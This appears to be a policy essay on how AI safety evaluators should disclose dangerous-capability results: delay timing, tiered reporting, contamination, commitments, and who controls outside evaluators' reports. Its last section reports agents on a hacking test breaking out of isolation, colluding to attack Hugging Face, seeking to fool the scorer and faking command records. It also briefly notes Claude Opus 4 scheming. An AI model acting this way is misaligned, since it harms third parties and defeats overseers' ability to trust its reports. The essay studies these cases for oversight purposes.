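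An older case falls within the same range. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students released their own version about six months later to show how easily a malicious person could do the same.

Withholding is still worthwhile if defenders can do something useful in half a year. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, think they can. They urged organisations to prepare at once because "The timeline is not years, it is months" (CyberScoop). Even Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the risk from hacking, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A June 2026 article on Lawfare took the opposite view,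 arguing that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

### What a delay buys defenders

Delaying publication by three months can give defenders a three-month head start. If attackers catch up in 4 to 7 months, a twelve-month delay gives defenders only that much of a head start, and for the rest of the year attackers know about the capability while many defenders don't.

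In this example, 100 computer systems are vulnerable to a new kind of AI attack. The evaluator immediately and privately warns the owners of 60 of them. The owners of the other 40 learn of the attack only on publication. After learning of it, each group repairs half of its remaining vulnerable systems every three months, so a system stays vulnerable for an average of 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 4.3 months, after its owner finds out. The table shows the average time a system is vulnerable while attackers know of the weakness.

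| When the evaluator publishes | Attackers catch up after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4.3 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| After 3 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| As soon as attackers catch up | 2.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.9 months |
| After 12 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months | 1.9 months |

A delay of three months reduces the average exposure by 30%. The 60 owners who got a warning have repaired half of their systems by the time attackers learn anything, and the other 40 are no worse off than if the evaluator had published at once. A delay of twelve months is about as bad as immediate publication if attackers need seven months to catch up, and worse if they need four. After twelve months, the 60 have repaired almost everything, but the 40 have spent 5 to 8 of those months facing attackers without knowing it.

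Delaying publication reduces exposure only if the evaluator privately warns owners of vulnerable systems first. If it tells nobody, a three-month delay leaves the average exposure unchanged at 4.3 months, because repairs and attacks both start three months later. If it could privately warn all 100 owners, a three-month delay would cut the average exposure to 2.2 months, and a longer delay would do no harm. In practice, a secret shared with every owner would soon leak.

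The calculation also assumes that attackers can use a published finding on the day it appears. This is nearly true of a finished exploit, but from a success rate they learn only that an attack may be worth the effort. If publication gives attackers little help, the case for delay is much weaker, and the 40 owners who hear last have more to lose from it. A three-month wait therefore makes most sense for the details that would let someone repeat an attack, and the headline score can often be published immediately.

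If no repair is possible, as with some pathogens, the table doesn't apply. A delay postpones the danger by 3 months, or by 4 to 7 months if the evaluator waits a year and attackers catch up at the rate seen in hacking. The extra time is worthwhile if somebody uses it to develop a vaccine.

The repair rate is the assumption that AI is most likely to change. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better methods of using such models. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly, but it made an exception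 because other software makers needed to act urgently.

Few defenders can work at that speed. Mozilla has expert programmers and can send updates to its users automatically. A hospital that runs an old scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, test it, and take the scanner out of use to install it. The hospital is also less likely than Mozilla to receive a private warning, so it would probably be among the 40.

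## Which parts of an evaluation can be published?

Several organisations have written rules for tiered disclosure, in which evaluators give some readers more detail than others. Almost everyone would publish the purpose of a test and withhold a working attack that has no defence. The rules differ on much of the rest, including details that readers need to judge what a score means.

Suppose a university team uses a public grant to build an agent that finds flaws in software. The team collects 60 tasks, each an old version of an open-source program with one flaw that its maintainers have since repaired. The agent runs on a commercial model and finds 33 of the 60 flaws. The team then tries it on the current versions of the same programs, and it finds nine flaws that nobody had reported. The team has to decide who may see the score, method, tasks, transcripts, code and nine unpatched flaws, and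 when.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, worked out one set of rules for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm with biology. The scheme reflects discussions with experts and the preliminary views of member companies.

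| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, background of any human participants, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers | Full threat models (detailed accounts of who might cause harm and how), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation techniques |
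| Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data that improves its biology scores, private datasets |

Under the scheme, evaluators share something more widely only if they are highly confident that it won't create an information hazard. For example, they publish a sample question but black out the name of the virus.

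The trusted tier includes other AI developers. Sharing methods with them may help companies test their own models properly, but it also means a rival company might see how an evaluator got the best performance out of a model, while the public and academics outside the network could not.

The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish their techniques, but the Frontier Model Forum didn't find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests publishing general principles, such as giving the model tools, and the number of hours evaluators spent. The flaw-finding team could say it spent 200 hours on elicitation and gave its agent a debugger, but would show the prompts only to trusted readers.

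The argument for secrecy is that a prompt that helps an evaluator find a dangerous ability can also help a criminal use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says developers and countries can cooperate on some research into testing for dangerous capabilities, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

The argument for openness is that readers can't otherwise tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Reporting the hours spent doesn't help much, because a team can spend 200 hours improving a bad prompt. Some of the experts wanted more openness whenever evaluators claim that a model lacks a capability. This is a good compromise because prompts that failed to draw out a dangerous ability are usually safer to publish than prompts that succeeded, although the failed prompts might work better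 on a stronger model.

The scheme also allows evaluators to share details of a model's weakness more widely after the developer fixes it or after a set time, such as 12 months. A time limit suits information that becomes less dangerous with age. A trick for getting past one model's safeguards is mostly useless once the developer withdraws the model, but a method for making a pathogen spread more easily will still work in ten years. For hacking, 12 months is probably too long because open-weight models catch up with closed ones so quickly.

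A result can also become less sensitive when a company releases the model. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American testing institutes by default withhold results for unreleased models from their counterparts in other countries, since a leak could help competitors and make companies less willing to cooperate. Once the model is out, the institutes could decide case by case whether to share results.

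### Two standards that ask for more

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published a guide in 2026 called *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible unless they have a reason to withhold something. At a minimum, they should explain the test's purpose and method, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

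For the flaw-finding agent, reporting uncertainty means publishing a confidence interval with the score. The agent found 55% of the flaws, but with only 60 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 67%. A team whose agent found 60% on a similar test couldn't reasonably claim that its agent was better.

ISED makes exceptions for dangerous datasets, for techniques that would help people misuse a model, and for test questions that developers might train on. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need to know about a weakness to repair it. These audiences roughly match the Forum's tiers, but under the Canadian guidance, unlike the Forum's, evaluators have to justify withholding something.

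The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of 28 items for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each item. Under STREAM, developers should report which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, whether they chose those scores before running the test, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before the company released the model.

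| | Frontier Model Forum | ISED | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Restrict unless confident that sharing is safe | Publish unless there is a reason not to | Publish, or have a third party vouch for what is missing |
| Elicitation | Effort and general principles | Settings and prompts, but not techniques that enable misuse | Methods, tools, limits and, if possible, example prompts |
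| Example task | One, with dangerous parts removed | Possibly an invented one if the real tasks are dangerous | At least one with an answer, and a note on whether it is typical |
| Interpretation | Main findings and risk level, with details for trusted networks | Limits on what the results mean | Conclusions, the evidence for them and what would have changed them |

A report that gave only the effort and general principles would not earn full marks for elicitation under STREAM. But STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. This would largely settle the conflict over prompts, as long as the independent body is competent and has enough time.

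The conflict over interpretation is harder to justify, and STREAM has the better rule. Explaining why a certain score counts as low risk seldom helps an attacker, though it might if the explanation identified the exact step where the model is most useful. Citizens and legislators need the explanation more than almost anything else, because they can't work out for themselves what 55% on a biology test means.

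STREAM grades only the report, so a company could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a perfect mark. But readers could then tell from the report that the test was poor.

### Much of what is missing is harmless

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose cards that were among the most detailed available. None of the three included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

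Some of the omitted details could hardly help a terrorist. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about problems in virology laboratories, which suggested that the newer model was no better. OpenAI had used an easier format, with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers used the format they recommend, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, but it didn't explain that this choice could hide an improvement.

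The problem also affects evaluations on subjects that aren't dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The database may miss settings that a company mentioned elsewhere, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

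Repeating tests would be worthwhile. About half of the sets of results with scores from several organisations contained a disagreement larger than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues used. But 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers usually have no second score to compare.

### Why evaluators hide some harmless tasks

A task may be worth keeping private even if it is safe to read. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers, a problem called contamination. A model can then score well by repeating memorized answers, and the test stops measuring ability.

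The flaw-finding team could publish 20 of its 60 tasks and hide the other 40. Suppose a later model can find 40% of such flaws on its own but has memorised the public tasks. It will score 100% on the 20 public tasks and about 40% on the hidden ones. The combined score of 60% would overstate the model's ability, but the gap between the public and hidden scores would reveal the memorisation.

Small gaps are harder to interpret. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 26 percentage points between the two parts. The team would need many more tasks to detect a model that had memorised only a few answers.

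Evaluators can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. A cooperative developer can remove files containing the string before training, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on one of them. But people may copy a task into a blog post without the string. Developers can also use published tasks to generate thousands of similar ones for training, which is why ISED thinks evaluators must keep a large proportion of a test private to reduce contamination substantially.

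Software flaws create a further difficulty because maintainers publish notes about the flaws they repair, so a model may have read about a flaw even if it has never seen the team's task. The team can choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, but the next model will probably have newer data. The team would do better to plant new flaws in real programs, as DARPA did for its contest, and keep those tasks hidden.

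Outsiders can rarely check for contamination. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of company transparency, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

Hiding tasks also hides mistakes in them. If one of the 40 programs can't run properly, every agent will fail that task and nobody outside the team will know why. Evaluators can reduce this problem by saying who wrote the tasks and who checked the answers, and by publishing a typical example. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple recall or difficult planning. Reed and colleagues point out that a single question, redacted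 if necessary, would give readers much of this information while keeping most of the benefits of secrecy.

### What readers can infer from silence

The Frontier Model Forum lets the tier of some information depend on the result. Researchers can publish more if a model turns out not to be dangerous, but if it is, they may publish only an overall risk level and keep most of the potentially harmful information private. This is sensible for a single report, but after many reports readers will notice that missing details often mean the model was found to be dangerous.

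Suppose evaluators test 100 models, and 20 of them cross a danger threshold. The evaluators publish details for 90% of the models below the threshold and 10% of those above it. They therefore say nothing about 8 of the 80 safer models and 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. Of the 26 models without details, 18 are dangerous, or about 69%. Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer:

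P(crossed | silence) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

A reader who knows only that 20% of models are dangerous should raise that estimate to 69% for a model whose details are missing and lower it to about 3% for one whose details are published, since only 2 of those 74 models crossed the threshold. An attacker can make the same calculation. If he chooses a model without published details, he is more than three times as likely to pick a dangerous one than if he chose at random.

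The strength of this clue depends on how often evaluators withhold details about safer models. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| Safer models with published details | Chance that a model without details is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% |

In the last row, evaluators treat both kinds of model alike, so readers learn nothing when a result is left out. Real evaluations may be close to this, because so many reports omit basic information for no particular reason. As reporting improves, readers will be able to infer more from what is missing. Campaigns for transparency could therefore make dangerous results harder to keep secret, even if they never force anyone to publish one.

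The calculation matters only if evaluators want to hide that a model crossed the threshold. If they publish the risk level, readers already know that, but the missing details may still reveal something more specific. For example, if the flaw-finding team always released its code after three months and then didn't, attackers could guess that the latest agent had found something serious and start looking for it.

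### Deciding before the test

Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the format of the report, and the tier of each part, before they know the result. If they always release the same things, readers can't infer anything from what is missing.

Deciding early also makes it harder to use safety as an excuse to hide poor results. Suppose the team had promised its funder a powerful tool, but the flaw-finding agent found only 3 of the 60 flaws. The team might then claim that its results were too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues want reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to check whether researchers have a good reason for the level of secrecy they request.

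Readers can't tell from a finished report when the team chose the format, so the team should register its plan, publicly or with a trusted body, before the first run. STREAM gives full credit for stating whether the team registered its interpretation of the results this way.

A fixed format means either always withholding details or always publishing them. In the example with 100 models, withholding them would mean losing 72 harmless reports, while publishing them would release details of all 20 dangerous models instead of 2. Evaluators can reduce both problems by immediately publishing only what would be safe even if the result were alarming, and releasing the rest on a date set in advance. Readers would still get all the information in the harmless reports, though some of it would arrive later.

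Companies can also announce every threshold crossing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a minimum, with detailed methods and results going to government bodies if they are too sensitive for the public. The paper also recommends that companies test each model with and without its safeguards, because a single "crossed" or "not crossed" result might not show whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it.

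An evaluator might promise to publish details every time except in an emergency. If only dangerous results count as emergencies, readers will know from the first missing report that a model is dangerous. An exception reveals less if it depends on something already public. For example, the flaw-finding team could announce that it will delay publishing its code if the number of unpatched flaws exceeds 50. It publishes that number anyway, so the delay reveals nothing new.

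A strict duty to publish could also discourage people from testing if they fear that a bad result will lead to a lawsuit. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks early. This protection would have to be narrow, because a company shouldn't escape responsibility for a dangerous product by publishing a report about it. The participants also supported sharing the general lessons with the public and the details with trusted technical bodies.

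### Sorting the flaw-finding agent

The team can now write a plan before its first run. It sets the dates in advance and applies them whatever the score.

| Part | Who sees it first | Reason | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and number of new flaws | Everyone | Warns defenders and gives attackers little practical help | As soon as the team has checked the results |
| Method | Everyone sees the model, tools, limits and scoring rules; reviewers see the prompts | Readers need the conditions to interpret the score, but the prompts would save attackers work | Outline with the score; prompts three months later |
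| Tasks | Everyone sees 20; reviewers see all 60 | The flaws are already public, but developers might train on the tasks | 20 with the score; 40 when the team retires the test |
| Transcripts | Reviewers | They contain the answers and show each step of the search | After three months for the 20 public tasks; when the test retires for the other 40 |
| Code | Reviewers and the maintainers of the tested programs | Anyone could use it immediately, so defenders need a head start | Three months after the score |
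| Unpatched flaws | The maintainers of the affected program | An attacker could exploit them at once | 30 days after a patch; a warning without technical details after 120 days if there is no patch |

The three-month delay is shorter than the 4 to 7 months open-weight models take to catch up at hacking, and the maintainers get the code early so they can use the time.

A team can easily misjudge whether a transcript is safe to publish. The transcript of a successful run on a hidden task includes the answer, so publishing it would contaminate the test. A transcript from one of the current programs might describe an unpatched flaw. The team has to check each transcript and withhold it until any hidden task or flaw in it is public.

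The unpatched flaws have a deadline because some maintainers are volunteers who may never reply. After 120 days, users learn that the program is unsafe and can switch to another. Even this warning helps attackers a little by telling them where to look. But without it, as long as the maintainers ignored the problem, users would be left with a program that the team knows is dangerous.

A biology team should use the same categories but different publication dates. If its agent designed a more transmissible virus, the team might have to keep the transcript private indefinitely and publish only the score and the outline of the method.

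The plan for releasing restricted material should be public. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that researchers immediately register that a restriction exists and why, even if they release the material later. Outsiders can then ask for the code when the three-month delay ends. Without a public date, a temporary delay can easily become permanent because people move on to other work.

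### Evidence for people who can't see everything

During the delay, the public has to take much of the team's account on trust, though the 40 hidden tasks allow some checks. The team can run another group's agent on them without showing them to anyone. If the team's own agent does much better on the 20 public tasks than on the hidden ones, readers have reason to suspect that its success comes from memory. But the team controls both the hidden tasks and the scoring, so an independent body would be a better host.

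The team can also prove that it had a document on a certain date without revealing the contents, using what cryptographers call a commitment. It runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code (64 characters in one common version). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. The team publishes the codes for its nine flaw reports, its hidden tasks and its transcripts along with the score. When it releases the files, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they are the originals.

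Before calculating a file's code, the team must add a long random number to the file. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents and check the guess. If the file contained only a score out of 60, for example, the outsider could calculate the codes for all 61 possible scores in less than a second and see which one matched. The team keeps the random number secret until it releases the file.

A commitment doesn't show that its contents are true, because a made-up flaw report produces a code just as a real one does. A dishonest team could also commit to ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, teams should publish a numbered list of all their commitments and eventually account for each one. The method works best for proving that the team found nine flaws before anyone else reported them, or that it didn't change its danger threshold after seeing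 the score.

Only someone who can see the hidden material can judge whether the results are sound. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers who can't safely publish their evidence show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors. The public would get a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined. If confidential review is also impossible, the researchers could still mention the result, but not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release.

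Under this rule, anyone who bases a claim on a secret test must either let someone check the test or make a weaker claim. A company may have excellent reasons for hiding a test of biological weapons knowledge, but those reasons don't make its conclusion more reliable.

A reviewer can catch problems without reading every transcript. Suppose that in 5 of the flaw-finding agent's 33 successes, the agent copied the answer from the web instead of finding the flaw. A reviewer who reads 10 of the 33 transcripts, chosen at random, has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one of these. After finding one, the reviewer would read the rest. The team should not choose the sample, because it could leave out the suspicious runs.

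The reviewer also needs to know what happened outside the sample, such as how the developer tested the model internally. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of access to this information. More detail helps outside evaluators check a company's claims, but it increases the security risk and the company's workload.

Limited access can weaken even an experienced reviewer's work. In 2026 staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A public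 statement that independent experts had reviewed the incident would be true, but misleading if it left out these limits.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports in which the evaluator says whether any redactions matter to the conclusions. This small addition would help readers a lot, because they can safely ignore a redacted file name but not a redacted paragraph explaining why the evaluator's main test failed.

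Independent review still appears to be unusual. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are too few to give an exact rate, and Navaie classified them alone. A grant could make such review more common by paying for the reviewer as well as the test. For the flaw-finding agent, it might fund a week's work by someone who knows software security and has no stake in the result.

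## Who decides whether an outside evaluator's findings are published?

The university team with the flaw-finding agent controls its own findings, so it can write its own publication plan. An outside evaluator who wants to test a company's unreleased model usually has to sign a contract first, and the contract may give the company a say in what the evaluator publishes. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers negotiate these contracts case by case, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so a reader who wants to know more can't tell which evaluator to ask.

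### Five ways to test a company's model

A developer or another client pays someone to build or run a commissioned test. An evaluator with early access tests a model before its release, under a confidentiality agreement. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for days or weeks. An auditor checks the company's claims against a stated standard. Other evaluators test whatever is on sale or free to download, without asking the developer.

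| Arrangement | Who usually pays | What the evaluator sees | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The developer or another client | Whatever the client supplies | Often the client |
| Early access | Varies; METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | An unreleased model and some internal information | The developer, at least for anything based on non-public information |
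| Embedded evaluator | Varies; METR takes no fee | Internal records and staff, within an agreed scope | The evaluator, but the developer can redact |
| Formal audit | Usually the audited company | Models, records and staff, in more depth at higher levels | The auditor decides the conclusions; the public may get a redacted version |
| Test without permission | The evaluator or its funders | Released products and open-weight models | Nobody |

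One organisation may work in several of these ways. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, and only three had no company involvement. All three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

METR can afford to refuse developers' money. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, which donors can't provide.

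### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

The best-known dispute over a commissioned test concerned FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard maths problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

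A contributor complained online in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, but had agreed orally not to train on them. Epoch AI was withholding some solutions for independent checks.

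The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced the previous December. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the earlier score was for a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. But until Epoch AI revised its paper, readers who saw the 25% had no way to know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and seen the answers. Concealing OpenAI's funding protected only OpenAI, since the test needed only its problems kept secret. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing any contract that stops it from naming who paid.

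### What developers get in return for access

METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire about internal matters. The same approval requirement applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

METR understood OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report as a check for confidential information, and said it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone in response. But the contract also let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

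This right matters because the private evidence is often the most important. METR was reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch serious misbehaviour partly by internal incidents OpenAI had told it about. If those incidents had suggested the opposite, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion. The reassurance is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if METR had been free to publish either conclusion.

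Redactions can make a finding hard to assess even when they don't affect its conclusions. For its test of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions from the public report, which included details and wording from the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions, but readers can't judge for themselves whether OpenAI's answers justified METR's confidence.

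Developers have more to lose as they show evaluators more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides access into three levels:

- **AL1:** The evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and learns little else about the model.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and train it further on new data.
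- **AL3:** The evaluator can examine all of the model's internal calculations and gets detailed information about its training data, safeguards and internal test results.

Training a model further can bring out a dangerous ability that prompts alone would miss. But word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several developers might carry one company's methods to another. A developer that grants AL3 access therefore has more reason to want control over the report than one that grants AL1.

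The developer also sets the timetable. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. An evaluator given only a week will find fewer problems, so the developer has less need to block publication.

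An evaluator can still gain more access and more editorial freedom at the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none of them had the right to approve the public report. METR said this arrangement gave it more access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier ones.

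Each company could also redact or anonymise private information about itself. Before approving any of that information for publication, it could leave the project without the public knowing that it had taken part, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company did so. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may have made the companies more willing to take part, but a customer or regulator deciding which company to worry about needs those comparisons.

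### What a clean record means when bad findings can disappear

Suppose five evaluators independently test a model that has a fault, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they can all publish, that is also the chance that the public learns of the fault. If the developer blocks every adverse finding, the public will never learn of it, and the published record will show no fault, just as it would for a model without one.

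If the developer blocks a share b of adverse findings, the chance that none is published is (1 − 0.3 × (1 − b))⁵. The last column gives the chance that the model has the fault when no adverse findings are published, for a reader who initially thought this was 50% likely. This calculation assumes that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there.

| Adverse findings blocked | Chance of a clean record despite the fault | Chance of a fault after a clean record |
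|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% |
| Half | 44% | 31% |
| 90% | 86% | 46% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

A clean record across five tests is reassuring if the developer blocks no reports, but tells the reader nothing if it blocks every unfavorable one. The developer can produce a similarly misleading record without blocking any reports, by inviting evaluators who are unlikely to find the fault or by leaving it out of their scope.

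Real evaluators are also less independent than the five in the example. If they all use similar prompts and get the same week of limited access, they will tend to miss the same things. If they miss exactly the same things, five tests are no better than one, and all five evaluators miss the fault 70% of the time.

Announcing that a test took place makes a blocked report easier to notice. Suppose a public register shows that five evaluators tested a model, and each had a 30% chance of finding a fault if there was one. The developer blocks every adverse finding, and 10% of the other reports never appear for harmless reasons. Each report then has a 37% chance of going missing if there is a fault, and a 10% chance if there isn't. A reader who initially put the chance of a fault at 50% should raise it to about 82% on seeing that two of the five reports are missing. The developer would also gain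 less from blocking a report if everyone could see that it was missing.

There are no public figures on how often developers block findings, but they clearly don't block all of them. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often it schemed and deceived. In 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Both disclosures are to Anthropic's credit, but neither was as damaging as a report of serious faults in a finished product would be. Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic later changed, and METR criticised an argument rather than reporting a newly discovered fault.

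### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the two research organisations published their reports on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

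*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the three investigators' work. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. OpenAI agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. It also gave feedback on the draft, which led them to make some changes to its structure, emphasis and tone.

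OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could easily have missed an agent that read the other agents' messages but refused to join the attack. In their private drafts, the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This is good evidence in favor of confidential review, since private criticism led OpenAI to share much better data.

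The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own commands, although the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

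OpenAI's power to redact therefore didn't keep unfavorable findings out of the published record. But the attack was already public, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden it by blocking the report. The case provides little evidence of what a developer would do with an equally serious finding that nobody else knew about.

OpenAI withheld some quantities and some information about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased others. As Charnock and colleagues recommend, the investigators said whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

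The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. The investigators could answer seven questions about the attack, but they couldn't examine whether it was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI had already said at a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but those events were outside the scope too.

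OpenAI added one of the seven questions itself, asking whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to attack in the permitted way, which led many agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on the test. An evaluator can reasonably answer a question like this as long as it can also add questions the developer would rather avoid.

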